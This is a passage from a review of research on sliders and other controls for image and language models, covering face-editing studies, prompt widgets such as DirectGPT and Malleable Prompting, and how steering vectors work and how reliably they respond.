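Dang and colleagues analysed the results of 138 people recruited online. Everyone completed tasks with one, two, three, four, five, eight and ten sliders. They did the whole series twice, once with plain sliders and once with a strip of five small pictures along each slider, showing how the face would look with that slider at five different positions. This kind of preview, called feedforward, shows the effect of an action before the user takes it, whereas feedback shows it afterwards. Moving any slider changed the face, so the software had to redraw the previews on all of them, which meant 50 pictures when there were ten sliders.

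Each additional slider added about 23 seconds to a task and raised the number of adjustments by an estimated 19 percent. With more sliders, people switched between them and moved them past the correct position more often. They also finished further from the target and rated the tasks as more demanding and frustrating.

Still, the number of adjustments grew far more slowly than the number of possible faces. With plain sliders, each new slider added about the same number of adjustments, as one would roughly expect if people set the sliders one at a time.

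Dang and colleagues recommend showing at most three to five sliders at once. They think this is probably a cautious limit, because sliders with clearer meanings should be easier to use. The estimate is a little uncertain because everyone started with one slider and worked up to ten. Practice should have helped with the larger panels, but the study took 45 minutes on average, so tiredness may have had the opposite effect.

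With plain sliders, participants tended to start at the top of the panel and try each slider in turn. Their first moves often took the face further from the target because they were finding out what the sliders did. With previews, they were more selective about which slider to move next. They made an estimated 17 percent fewer adjustments and overshot 28 percent less often, and the number of adjustments stopped rising at about four sliders.

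But the previews produced no significant improvement in speed, final accuracy or rated workload. Any time people saved on moving the sliders may have gone into studying the previews and waiting for them to update, which took between 0.7 and 2.5 seconds. Some people found the previews distracting. Of the 51 who commented on how easy the sliders were to interpret, 37 percent said they preferred the version with previews and 8 percent preferred the plain one. The most commonly requested improvement was labels.

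Text previews would probably take longer to compare. A person can compare five small faces at a glance but has to read five versions of an email, which may be why DimSteer shows samples only for the two ends of each slider.

GANSlider had no condition in which people typed instructions, so it can't show whether sliders were a good way to do the task. Describing a stranger's face precisely enough for a model to reproduce it would probably be even harder than using the sliders. The task also gave people an image to copy. Someone making a picture of their own rarely has one, and may use the sliders to decide what they want.

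### Sliders on image models that take prompts

StyleGAN2 started each face from random numbers, but the image models that followed start from a written description, so users no longer depend on sliders alone. In *Concept Sliders* (2023), Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues trained a small set of changes to a model's weights, the numbers it learned during training, to control a single quality such as age. They derived these changes from contrasting prompts or pairs of pictures. The model runs with *W* + *α*Δ*W*, where *W* is the original weights, Δ*W* is the changes, and the slider sets *α*. A user can write "a portrait of a doctor" and then make the doctor older without rewriting the prompt. In the perceptual evaluation, people judged finished images made with and without sliders intended to repair flaws such as distorted hands. Their judgements measure image quality, but don't show whether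 someone with a particular age in mind would reach it sooner by dragging or by typing.

More recent systems let the user write an edit, such as "Make it full of ivy", and set its strength with a slider. This seems sensible, since words like "slightly" are imprecise about amounts. But the sliders aren't yet reliable. *SliderEdit++* (2026), from Adobe Research and the University of Maryland, reports that with existing methods the picture can jump abruptly as the slider moves, or change in the wrong direction for part of its range. Sliders used together can also interfere with one another.

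These faults undermine the main reason for having a slider. Suppose someone wants ivy on half of a wall, and positions 5, 6 and 7 cover 25, 80 and 70 percent of it. None of the three gives the right amount, and moving from 6 to 7 removes ivy when it should add it. Halving the range, as with the Warmth slider, wouldn't reliably work here. To address this, the researchers train the model on the whole path between the slider's two ends, whereas earlier methods trained it only on the ends. Their system is also about three to twenty times faster than existing slider methods, so users wait less for each picture.

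A slider that always changes an image in the right direction can still be hard to use if most of the visible change happens in one small part of its range. *UniSlider* (2026) tries to make equal movements produce equal visible changes. In its user study, 25 people made 881 comparisons between sliders from seven methods. They dragged a slider back and forth to see two methods' results at matching strengths, then chose which was better overall and which spread the change more evenly. Both questions compared sliders with each other, so the answers can't show whether dragging a slider would get someone to the picture they want sooner than typing an instruction such as "a bit less ivy".

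## Experiments with controls added to prompts

Studies of image sliders mostly compare one slider with another. For text, researchers have compared controls with typed instructions more directly, usually by adding controls to the prompt. These controls let people point at the part of a text to change, choose among options the AI suggests, or set how strongly the model follows a single phrase.

### Pointing at the part to change

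To replace one word in a long passage, a chatbot user has to describe which word they mean, say what should happen to it, and ask for the rest to stay the same. *DirectGPT* (Masson, Malacria and colleagues, 2024) describes an interface where the user selects the word and types only the change they want, such as "synonym". The interface sends the model the whole passage with a blank where the word was, asks for a replacement, and inserts the answer into the blank. Because the model writes only the replacement, it can't change the rest of the passage.

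The user can also drag objects into the prompt, for example to ask for a line from a particular petal to a particular point. After each prompt, DirectGPT adds a button to a toolbar, so a prompt like "synonym" becomes a tool that the user can apply to other words with a click. An undo button reverses each change. This design closely follows Shneiderman's description of direct manipulation, except that the user still has to wait for the model.

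Twelve people with experience of programming and ChatGPT edited stories, JavaScript code and simple drawings, using both DirectGPT and a replica of ChatGPT. Both ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is now several generations old. With DirectGPT, people took about half as long (56 seconds per task instead of 117) and needed about half as many prompts (1.9 instead of 3.7), and their prompts were 72 percent shorter. They reached the three-minute limit in 8 percent of tasks with DirectGPT and 35 percent with the replica.

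Pointing helped more with prose and drawings than with code. On a five-point scale of closeness to the target, people rated their results with DirectGPT 1.6 points higher for prose, 1.2 higher for drawings and 0.1 higher for code. The difference for code could easily be chance. Code has names and a clear order, so a person can type "the first inner for loop" and the model can find it. Words in prose are harder to specify, and one participant called it "horrible" to have to identify them by paragraph, sentence and occurrence. These results fit the theory that pointing is most useful for things that are in view but hard to name.

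For each kind of material, one of the four tasks required changing the whole thing, by putting a story into the future tense, translating a program into Python, or turning a picture upside down. All twelve participants did these tasks by typing an ordinary prompt without selecting anything. They typed the prompts into DirectGPT, which they all preferred overall, so this isn't quite a preference for chat, but pointing didn't help with these tasks. The other three tasks in each set called for local edits, so the averages probably overstate the benefit for someone who mostly asks for whole new drafts. Masson and colleagues also note that typing "all red circles" may be easier than selecting each circle.

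DirectGPT made it easier to rule out unwanted changes. One participant found it "basically impossible" to check that the ChatGPT replica had changed only what they asked. With DirectGPT, someone who selects the greeting of an email and types "warmer" only has to check the greeting, because they can be sure that the rest of the email, including the deadline in the second paragraph, hasn't changed.

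Eight participants wrote to the replica as they might to a person, with thanks, encouragement or "please", but stopped doing so with DirectGPT. One said DirectGPT felt more like a tool and not like "an assistant with whom I have to converse". Johnson and Roberts had wondered whether people would prefer a tool or an assistant. All twelve participants preferred the tool for these editing tasks, but the experimenters had set the goals, so nobody needed an assistant's help in deciding what to do.

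### Choosing from suggested options

Selecting a paragraph doesn't help a person who can't say what is wrong with it. In *Dynamic Prompt Middleware*, Drosos, Williams and colleagues (2025) tried to help such people by having a language model write a new panel of options for each prompt. If someone asks for an explanation of a spreadsheet formula, the panel might offer a level of detail, areas to focus on and a learning objective, with starting values already selected. The options appear as radio buttons, checkboxes and text boxes. When the user changes one, the system updates the model's instructions and the model writes a new answer. Users can also ask in words for more controls, and pin the useful ones so they apply to later questions.

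Sixteen people used this version and another with a fixed panel, whose options came from a survey of 38 employees at a large software company. Both ran on GPT-4 Turbo. Participants used them to get explanations of formulas, code and articles, and advice on analysing and displaying data. On a seven-point scale, they rated the effectiveness of the generated controls at 6.4 on average and the fixed ones at 5.8, a statistically significant difference. They also felt less need for further control with the generated panel. But they didn't report understanding the material significantly better, and in a direct comparison they found the generated panel slightly more demanding.

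Drosos and colleagues didn't compare either version with a plain chatbot, because people in their survey had said they wanted control over the AI's answers. But the survey doesn't show that a panel gives people more control than a follow-up message would. The study is evidence that people prefer tailored panels to generic ones, but it didn't test whether either is better than typing.

Participants often complained that they couldn't predict what an option would do. When one person changed the level of expertise, the number of examples changed too. For others, changing the length of an answer changed which systems it recommended. Another participant saw no real difference between "beginner" and "intermediate" until they asked for a longer answer, and concluded that some options cancel others out. Such side effects are to be expected, because each option only adds an instruction to the same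 prompt. The panel makes the options look independent, much as the labels on Norman's refrigerator did with its controls.

One participant wanted a slider for the number of examples, but five thought finer settings would be hard to tell apart. They may have been right about explanations, where it isn't obvious what "slightly more advanced" would look like.

*PromptCanvas* (Amin, Kühle and colleagues, 2026) gave writers controls that stay on the screen throughout a project. Each control is a small card with a label and a value in words. A parent rewriting "The Three Little Pigs" might create a card labelled "Three Pigs' Names", ask for names that rhyme, and click on the set they like. Writers arrange the cards on a canvas around the draft, and when they press a button, the model rewrites the draft to match the active cards. The experiments test whether keeping instructions in view and suggesting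 new ones helps writers. They can't show whether sliders help people express amounts, because the cards have no numerical scale.

In the first experiment, 18 people wrote an email and a short story with PromptCanvas and with a chatbot, both running on GPT-4o. On a standard questionnaire about support for creative work, PromptCanvas scored 82 out of 100 and the chatbot 62. Sixteen of the 18 preferred PromptCanvas. One participant, who was writing about a future in which AI controls society, used a suggestion about AI interfering in national politics and said they couldn't have thought of it otherwise. This is the advantage of recognition over recall, though a chatbot could have made the same suggestion if asked for ideas.

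The second experiment compared PromptCanvas with Wordcraft, a writing tool with built-in commands such as "rewrite" and "continue". The 18 new participants rated PromptCanvas 83 for creative support and Wordcraft 56. They also felt more control over the result with PromptCanvas (5.9 compared with 4.3 on a seven-point scale), but not a significantly stronger sense of authorship. PromptCanvas responded in 4.5 seconds on average and Wordcraft in 8.7, which may account for some of the difference.

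Amin and colleagues write in their abstract that participants found PromptCanvas reduced cognitive load, but none of the workload ratings differed significantly between PromptCanvas and the chatbot after the researchers corrected for multiple tests. Stories and emails written with PromptCanvas had a more varied vocabulary and scored as harder to read. Those scores come from formulas that don't measure whether the writing was better.

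Participants complained of clutter, and a professional writer found it cumbersome to move more than ten or twelve cards. One person thought the cards were unnecessary for short replies, and another couldn't tell which parts of the text had changed after a rewrite. The researchers also found the output got worse when many cards applied to a short text, because the instructions competed and the model ignored some of them. In the first experiment's story task, people had about 12 cards to choose from on average, but only three or four were active when they asked for a rewrite. That is close to the three to five sliders Dang and colleagues recommended for editing faces.

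Ten people from the first group later used PromptCanvas for two weeks on work they chose themselves. On average, they asked for a rewrite based on their cards nine times and typed an ordinary prompt six times, so even people who liked the cards still needed to type some instructions.

### Turning a phrase into a slider

None of these tools has a control for degree, such as how friendly an email should be. Malleable Prompting, a technique from *From Words to Widgets for Controllable LLM Generation*, adds one by letting people turn any phrase in their prompt into a widget. In the prompt "Write a friendly email in two paragraphs to a colleague who missed a deadline", they can make "friendly" a slider, "two paragraphs" a stepper (a number with buttons to raise and lower it), and "colleague" a dropdown that also offers "manager" or "client". They can also turn a phrase such as "include a new date"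 into a toggle. The system can also choose the phrases and widgets itself.

Dropdowns and steppers simply swap words in the prompt. Sliders and toggles work on the word probabilities. The system first separates the phrase from the task, so that it has one prompt asking for an email and another asking for a friendly email. Before each new word, the model computes the probabilities under both prompts. For any candidate word, the effect of the phrase is

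*F* = log *p*(word, with the phrase) − log *p*(word, without the phrase).

The slider sets a number, *λ*, that multiplies this effect:

log *p*(word, at setting *λ*) = log *p*(word, without the phrase) + *λF*.

At *λ* = 0 the phrase has no effect, and at *λ* = 1 the model behaves as it would with the ordinary prompt. Values above 1 exaggerate the phrase's effect. This applies the idea of classifier-free guidance to one phrase at a time.

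Suppose the next word might be "thrilled", and that "friendly" raises its probability from 0.02 to 0.06. The phrase has tripled the probability, so *F* is log 3. Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying the numbers themselves, so *λ* = 2 triples the probability twice, to 0.02 × 3 × 3 = 0.18. The probabilities of all the words then no longer add up to 1, and the system has to rescale them. If the other words keep their proportions to one another, the results are:

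| Slider setting (*λ*) | Before rescaling | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 0.54 | 0.38 |

If the phrase makes a word less likely, moving the slider up makes it even less likely. The slider has seven positions, from 0 to 3 in steps of 0.5. Equal steps don't change a word's probability by equal amounts, though readers may still perceive them as equal steps in friendliness.

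With several sliders, the system calculates each phrase's effect separately and adds the effects, so it can count overlapping effects twice. If "friendly" and "enthusiastic" each triple the probability of "thrilled", the two sliders together raise it to 0.18 before rescaling, even at their default setting of 1. A model given both adjectives in one prompt might raise the probability much less, because their meanings overlap. The researchers acknowledge that qualities such as "funny" and "professional" depend on context and can't be fully separated.

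Unlike steering vectors, which can also be used for such sliders, the method needs no preparation for each new phrase. However, it requires extra computation for every word. A prompt with three sliders requires five calculations instead of the one needed for an ordinary prompt, although the system can run them in parallel.

Two sets of sample texts show that the sliders work, but that other content can change too. One prompt asked for a playful explanation of what a language model can and can't do. At setting 0, the text includes a warning that the model may produce incorrect or biased information and that people should evaluate its output critically. At settings 1, 2 and 3, the jokes increase and the warning is missing. Setting 1 is equivalent to an ordinary prompt, so typing "in a playful way" could also have removed the warning. These are single samples, but someone checking only the tone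 could easily miss the omission.

### How well the sliders respond

The researchers compared their sliders with numeric instructions in the prompt, such as "formality: 2/7". They tested both methods on 100 writing prompts using Qwen3-8B, a fairly small open model with about eight billion parameters. GPT-5-mini then rated how strongly each text showed the intended trait on a scale of 1 to 7. On average, each step up raised the rating by 0.61 points with the sliders and 0.32 points with numeric instructions. The ratings are only a rough guide, since GPT-5-mini agreed moderately with three of the researchers on a sample of 126 texts.

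Sliders helped with some traits much more than others. For tenseness, the slope rose from 0.10 with numeric instructions to 0.99 with the slider, and for anger it rose from 0.17 to 0.81. But five of the 35 traits did no better with sliders, including warmth, whose slope fell from 0.40 to 0.25, and friendliness, whose slope fell from 0.34 to 0.10. Perhaps the model already writes in a friendly way, so the phrase changes little and leaves little for the slider to multiply.

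The test also used a much wider range than the users' slider. Its seven settings ran from *λ* = −10 to *λ* = 10, about 3.3 apart, so the whole slider, from 0 to 3, fits between two neighbouring test settings. The researchers chose 3 as the maximum because the effect levelled off at about 3.3, the first test setting above zero. The slope of 0.61 is therefore good evidence that the method can strengthen and suppress traits, but it gives almost no evidence about whether position 4 on a user's slider is reliably friendlier than position 3. Users need that reliability to find the right setting by repeated halving.

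Clicking a slider's phrase highlights the words the slider has affected. Green marks words that are more likely than they would be with that slider at zero, and red marks words that are less likely. To test whether the highlights also predict the effect of moving the slider, the researchers changed one slider and recalculated the probability of each word in the existing text. The probabilities of the highlighted words moved in the predicted direction 81.4 percent of the time.

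That figure overstates how well the highlights predict changes. Words with no highlight, which served as a baseline, still matched 67.2 percent of the time. Green highlights were right 85 percent of the time, but red ones were right only 58 percent of the time, which is worse than the baseline. The prediction and the result also come from the same underlying probabilities, so some agreement is built in. When a person actually moves the slider, the model writes a new text, which may not contain the highlighted word. The highlights are a useful hint about where a phrase has had an effect, but users can't tell from them what the next draft will contain.

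### Matching a target text

Like the face-editing study, the Malleable Prompting experiment gave participants targets to reproduce. The targets were finished texts, and participants had to find instructions that would produce them. Researchers call this a Jeopardy evaluation, after the quiz show in which contestants see the answer and supply the question.

The twelve participants used AI writing tools daily and considered themselves fairly experienced at prompting. Each had 15 minutes with Malleable Prompting and 15 with a chat interface, both running on Qwen3-8B. In one of the two tasks, participants wrote about a change of schedule, first informally to a colleague, then formally and persuasively to a manager in bullet points, and finally as a formal apology to a client. They could edit the text only through the interface. Raters who didn't know which interface had produced a text then checked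 whether it met four criteria, such as the right recipient and tone.

Texts met an average of 3.61 out of 4 criteria with Malleable Prompting and 3.31 with chat (*p* = .036). If everyone finished all three versions, those averages represent about 130 and 119 criteria out of 144. The difference is worth taking seriously, but it is modest, and with so few people a handful of different judgements could have removed it.

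Participants' ratings differed by much more. On seven-point scales, they gave Malleable Prompting 5.9 for adjusting and steering the output and chat 4.0. The scores were 6.0 and 3.1 for discovering new preferences, and 6.3 and 3.3 for understanding how a change in the prompt affected the output. For conveying the preferences they already had in mind, the measure closest to the purpose of prose and controls, the scores were 6.0 and 4.8, and the difference wasn't statistically significant (*p* = .141). A study of 12 people could easily miss a difference of that size, so this doesn't show that the two are equal. The ratings suggest that people found the controls more clearly useful for changing a draft than for saying what they initially wanted.

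In the two parts of the study together, the target-matching tasks and a free session on their own writing, participants created 530 widgets:

| What the widget controlled | Sliders | Toggles | Dropdowns | Steppers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tone | 143 | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| Content | 33 | 83 | 30 | 3 |
| Audience | 2 | 2 | 43 | 0 |
| Length | 53 | 1 | 1 | 17 |
| Format | 46 | 34 | 11 | 11 |

The pattern makes sense because tone varies by degree, a fact is either in the text or not, and an audience is one of several kinds of people. Surprisingly, people mostly used sliders for length, though they could have set it exactly with a stepper. But not every widget was a free choice, because the system could create widgets automatically. Its instructions were to treat words such as "formal" and "concise" as matters of degree and phrases such as "for my boss" as a choice from a list. Later adjustments are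 better evidence of what people valued, and 86 percent of them were to sliders.

Eleven of the twelve participants said they had trouble expressing degree in words. One had asked the chat interface for something shorter, hoping for half the length, and got a fifth. Another tried a slider's maximum first "to find where the boundary is", because the middle settings meant nothing until then. Eight said that typing alone was often better for simple, well-defined tasks. Five went back to typing when no widget covered the quality they wanted, as the theory predicts.

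### What the targets could and couldn't test

The four criteria for each target came from the same list of dimensions that the researchers used to design the widgets, such as audience, tone, length and format. Anyone who identified those dimensions in the target had a widget ready for each. A target that depended on an exception or on the reader's history, such as "apologise, but not for the delay she caused", might have favoured typing. However, the researchers wrote the targets with the help of the chat interface and checked that either interface could reproduce them.

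A bigger problem for the case for sliders is that the experiment didn't test the precision they are supposed to add. The criteria were categories, such as formal or informal and bullet points or paragraphs, and raters marked each one as met or not met. No target required formality at level 5 rather than level 6, and a person could have stated most of the criteria in one short sentence. A fairer test would give each target text a hidden position on a scale, as Dang and colleagues did with faces, and measure whether people get closer to it by dragging a slider or by typing.

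If the widgets did not help through precision, they may have helped by keeping the current instructions in view and removing old ones when they change. When someone in a chat asks for an informal note to a colleague and then for a formal letter to a client, the first request stays in the conversation, whereas changing a dropdown from "colleague" to "client" removes the old instruction. A PromptCanvas participant similarly said that each new prompt in a chat pushes the last one out of sight, while the cards show which instructions are in force. If this explanation is right, dropdowns that only rewrite the prompt should help almost as much as sliders that adjust probabilities.

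The chat interface also lacked several Malleable Prompting features unrelated to widgets, including a map of earlier versions and the ability to add suggested preferences to a short prompt. Participants used the suggestions for 22 of their 24 first prompts and sent 17 of those unchanged, and all twelve valued the feature. The suggestions probably account for much of the large difference in ratings for discovering new preferences. A chatbot with a "suggest improvements" button might have done nearly as well.

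### Whether a stronger model would close the gap

GPT-3.5 Turbo and Qwen3-8B are much weaker than the models most people now use. When people used the chat interface to ask GPT-3.5 Turbo to remove a smiley face's nose, it often removed the eyes as well. A current model would rarely make that mistake, so typed instructions would probably do better if either experiment were repeated with one.

Some of the advantage of adding controls to prompts should remain as models improve. Masson and colleagues point to earlier Wizard of Oz experiments, in which a hidden person who understood ordinary language played the part of the system. People still preferred to combine language with direct manipulation, especially for objects that were hard to describe. Users have to write the description however capable the model is, and a better model doesn't help them think of a request unless it offers suggestions.

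Amounts are harder to predict. In Tabach's experiment, Claude Haiku 4.5 treated "slightly" and "somewhat" as the same instruction, even though it is a much more capable model than GPT-3.5 Turbo. *Funny or Persuasive, but Not Both* (2026) found that prompting also lost some control over a text when the prompt set two traits at once, such as humour and persuasiveness. This matters more in practice than how well a model handles "formality: 2/7" alone, because people rarely want to adjust only one quality.

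The tests of Malleable Prompting found the same weakness, and found that sliders only partly avoid it. These are the average slopes when the researchers set one, two or three traits together, with GPT-5.4 as the judge:

| Traits set at once | Numeric instructions | Sliders |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.26 | 0.43 |

With two traits, the sliders hardly weakened, while numeric instructions lost about a third of their effect. With three, the sliders weakened badly too, but they were still about as responsive as numeric instructions were for a single trait. A request for an email that is warmer, shorter and more direct already involves three traits.

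Sliders of this kind might also be harder to add to a stronger model. The researchers used an open model because they had to read its word probabilities and change how it picked each word. A tool that can only send text to a model and receive text back can't do either. It could still show a Friendly slider, but the slider could only write something like "friendly: 5/7" into the prompt.

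## How steering vectors work and how reliably they respond

The sliders in Malleable Prompting strengthen a phrase in the prompt. A slider can also work without a phrase, by adding a steering vector for a trait to the model's activations as it writes. Most of the evidence about steering vectors comes from open models, because the method requires access to the activations. Turning up the steering strength usually produces more of the trait on average, but it can also change qualities the slider's label doesn't mention, make the text less fluent, and reduce the trait in some texts.

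### Building the vector

The usual method, called difference of means, compares texts that show a trait with texts that don't. To make a vector for warmth, a researcher takes four steps:

1. Collect a set of warm texts and a set of cold ones. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, used 500 texts that showed a trait and 500 for comparison.
2. Run each text through the model and record the activations at one layer, often near the middle. Averaging over the tokens gives one list of numbers per text.
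3. Average the lists for the warm texts, then do the same for the cold ones.
4. Subtract the cold average from the warm average. The result is the steering vector, *v*.

While the model writes an email, the system takes the activations *h* at the same layer and replaces them with

*h*′ = *h* + *αv*,

where *α* is the steering strength, which the slider sets. At zero the model behaves as usual, and a negative strength should make the email colder. The model's weights stay the same throughout.

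Real models use thousands of numbers for each token, but this example uses two. If the warm texts average (5, 2) and the cold texts average (3, 2), subtracting the cold average from the warm one gives the vector (2, 0). At a strength of 0.5, adding the vector changes activations of (4, 6) to (5, 6).

The subtraction removes what the two sets have in common, such as ordinary grammar, but keeps everything that differs on average. If the warm texts are also longer, the vector will partly reflect length as well as warmth. *Beyond Multiple Choice* (Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian, 2025), a study of steered summaries, therefore used pairs of texts that differed mainly in one quality.

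The number of examples matters too. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025), a separate study of Llama 2, found that vectors built from 5 to 30 random examples of the same behaviour varied widely, while those built from 200 to 500 were nearly identical.

### Features from a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a long list of directions, called features, using only a few at a time. It approximates the activations as

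*h* ≈ *b* + *a*₁*d*₁ + *a*₂*d*₂ + … + *a*ₘ*d*ₘ,

where each *d* is a feature's direction, each *a* is how active that feature is, and *b* is a constant. For any one token, most of the *a*s are zero. To steer with a feature, the system adds its direction to the activations, just as it would add a difference of means. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, combine several features, choosing those whose activity differs most between wanted and unwanted answers.

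With a difference of means, someone has to name the trait before collecting examples. A sparse autoencoder finds its directions, called features, first, and software then labels each one based on the texts in which it is active. This appeals to interface designers because it provides a ready-made catalogue of controls that people could browse and recognise.

However, a feature's label describes the text that activates it, which may be a poor guide to what the model writes when someone turns the feature up. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) describes tests of 29 features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a model now several generations old. Raising a feature labelled "Gender bias awareness" from −5 to 5 increased the model's gender bias score by 10 percent, though a user might have expected it to fall. It also raised the age bias score by 13 percent. A feature for anti-abortion views raised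 the share of anti-immigration answers by about 22 percentage points, while the feature specifically about immigration changed it by only 4.

Another feature, "Multiple perspectives and balance", did roughly what its name suggests. Turning it up to 5 cut the age bias score by 17 percent and the disability bias score by 7 percent, with little loss of accuracy. These were multiple-choice tests of a few features out of millions, so they don't show how often a feature's effects differ from its label. Anthropic also found in preliminary tests that prompts had side effects comparable to those of steering features.

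A direction that detects a concept well can still be bad at making a model produce it. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested several ways of finding directions in two small Gemma models. One was a linear probe, a simple classifier that separates texts with a concept from texts without it. Directions from these probes were among the best at detection but scored only 0.10 out of 2 as steering vectors.

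### Why a Warmth slider can change the length

Even two accurately labelled directions can overlap, and this overlap is the simplest source of off-target effects. Researchers measure it by the cosine of the angle between the directions, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. If the cosine between the directions for warmth and length is 0.6, moving the activations one unit towards warmth also moves them 0.6 units towards length.

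A sender who wants a warmer email of the same length could correct for this by hand, but the correction also affects the warmth:

| Adjustment | Total change in warmth | Total change in length |
|---|---|---|
| Raise Warmth by 1 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Lower Length by 0.6 | 0.64 | 0.00 |
| Raise Warmth by 0.36 | 1.00 | 0.22 |
| Lower Length by 0.22 | 0.87 | 0.00 |

The errors shrink each time, and the sender would end up with Warmth at about 1.56 and Length at −0.94. Software could make the same correction automatically by removing the part of the warmth vector that points towards length. But the corrected push has to be 1.25 units long to produce one unit of warmth, and if the cosine were 0.9, it would have to be 2.3 units long. The more two traits overlap, the harder the system has to push to separate them, and hard pushes damage the text.

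Hoppe, Khachaturov and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time*, found overlaps like this between personality traits in Llama-3-8B, notably between extraversion and openness. When they used separately trained vectors to try to make the model more extraverted, more neurotic and less agreeable at once, extraversion rose only from 3.5 to 3.6 on a five-point scale. Perplexity, a measure of how hard a text is for a language model to predict, nearly tripled, which usually means the writing has become strange or broken.

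Training each new vector on activations that the earlier vectors had already shifted worked much better. Extraversion then rose to 4.2 and neuroticism from 2.9 to 4.1, while agreeableness fell from 4.0 to 2.6. Perplexity still rose by 46 percent.

The cosine between two steering vectors doesn't explain every off-target effect. When Braun and colleagues steered summaries written by Qwen 32B, increasing toxicity made the summaries more negative, but changing sentiment didn't significantly change toxicity. The cosine is the same in both directions, so it can't explain this difference by itself. Negative text often isn't toxic, and the model's safety training also suppresses toxic text. Later layers also transform what the vector adds, so the effect on the output can differ from the change at the layer where the vector was added.

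Steering a model towards one quality does not always produce the other qualities that usually accompany it. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that Qwen3.6-27B's normal compassionate answers averaged several hundred tokens. When researchers steered the model from malicious behaviour towards compassion, its answers remained far shorter. Steering an email to be warmer might therefore leave it short, but a designer would have to measure this for each vector.

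Goyal and Daumé point out that most evaluations test whether steering changes the intended property, but few test whether it leaves related properties alone. An overall score can hide unintended changes. For example, *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity*, a comparison of steering in the context of social bias, reports that in fine-tuned models, vectors intended to suppress stereotyped outputs mainly suppressed unrelated outputs.

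### What happens as the strength rises

Output can change abruptly as a steering vector's strength increases. *Harnessing the Latent Space* (Subramani, 2026) looks back at the 2022 work that introduced the term "steering vector" and used a small version of GPT-2. Steering the sentence "the taste is excellent!" towards negative sentiment changed nothing at strengths of 0.5 and 1.0. At 1.5, the model described the taste as "bitter and bitter taste is bitter taste is bitter", so none of these settings produced mild criticism.

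Taimeskhanov and colleagues worked out how a simplified model, in which a concept is just a set of words, would respond to steering, then tested their predictions on eleven real models. As the steering strength rises, the presence of the concept mostly follows an S-shaped curve, growing slowly, then quickly, then levelling off. A slider with evenly spaced strengths would therefore produce most of its effect in one part of its range.

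Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested how well the steered model predicted ordinary text. Near zero, the performance loss grows with the square of the steering strength in either direction, so doubling the strength roughly quadruples the loss. They conclude that steering always harms overall performance. This is less of a concern for someone writing an email. Most ordinary text isn't especially warm, so a model steered to be warmer will predict it slightly worse even if its emails are excellent.

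At very high strengths, the prompt has little effect on what the model writes. Models rescale their activations before choosing a word, so the proportions between the numbers matter more than their size. In the two-number example, a strength of 100 turns (4, 6) into (204, 6). If the 6 represented the missed deadline, it would now have almost no influence. When the researchers steered models towards joy at a strength of 200, the most likely next words included "happiness", "ecstatic" and "laughter", whatever the text was about.

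The useful range lies between these extremes and varies from text to text, because the strength at which a given word becomes most likely depends on the words before it. A setting that suits a reminder might be too strong for a condolence letter.

The first serious damage to the summaries was hard to see. Braun and colleagues found that above a strength of about 2, models began to invent facts that fitted the trait, and they started repeating words only at higher strengths. Steering for sentiment led models to invent more facts than steering for readability. In the email, too much warmth might first produce a kind remark about a lunch that never happened. The sentence would read well, so a sender checking only the tone could miss it.

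Increasing a steering vector's strength can also undo some of its effect. On Llama 1B, steering towards simpler language lowered the average reading-difficulty score from 6.0 to 4.9 at a strength of 1. At a strength of 2, the score rose back to 5.4, and the spread of scores between summaries doubled. Larger models could be steered at higher strengths before their writing got worse.

### Giving the numbers a meaning

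A steering strength of 1 does not correspond to a fixed amount of change in the text, so a panel of identical sliders would hide how differently traits respond. *Persona Dosing* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared how far different traits in Qwen3-8B could be pushed with difference-of-means vectors while the text stayed coherent. On a scale of 0 to 100, scored by GPT-4.1-mini, the model reached 99 for making things up and 90 for sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with the user), but only 3 for evil.

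They built a more flexible controller that adjusts the direction of the push to suit the current activations. To calibrate it for each trait, they measured the response at several strengths on ten questions, fitted a curve, and used the curve to look up the strength for any target score. When they set target sycophancy scores of 20, 40, 60 and 80 for Qwen, the averages on ten new questions were 12.9, 37.1, 56.3 and 80.5.

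Across seven traits and three models, the averages missed their targets by about 5 to 6 points, which is accurate enough for a slider with perhaps ten steps. However, the controller could reach only 14 to 22 of the 28 targets on each model, so some sliders would lack part of their range.

The raw strength needed to reach a given score also differed between traits. With a later version of the Qwen controller, a score of 60 required a strength of 1.22 for evil, 0.87 for sycophancy and 0.61 for making things up. Jin and colleagues had to measure the curves again after updating the controller, which suggests a product would have to recalibrate its sliders with each new model.

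### Steering compared with prompting

AxBench, the best-known test of steering against prompting, used 500 concepts and two models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. A judge model gave each text three scores from 0 to 2, for whether it contained the concept, answered the instruction, and was fluent. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three, a kind of average that is zero if any of them is zero. For each concept and steering method, AxBench tried 14 strengths on half the instructions and used the best one on the other half.

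In tests by Wu and colleagues, prompting beat every steering method, with an average score of 0.89. A new method that trains a single direction to both detect and produce a concept scored 0.54, difference of means scored 0.24, and sparse autoencoder features scored 0.17. Prompting improved markedly with the larger model, while steering mostly didn't. Increasing the steering strength made the models follow the instructions less well with every steering method.

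AxBench is weaker evidence about a Warmth slider because its concepts came from sparse autoencoder labels, which tend to describe particular words or subjects more than broad qualities of writing. Warmth varies by degree, so a sentence can't specify it as exactly as it can name the Golden Gate Bridge. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) supports this distinction. In its tests, steering could match or beat prompting on the broadest goals but fell well behind as the goals became more specific, while prompting did about equally well at every level.

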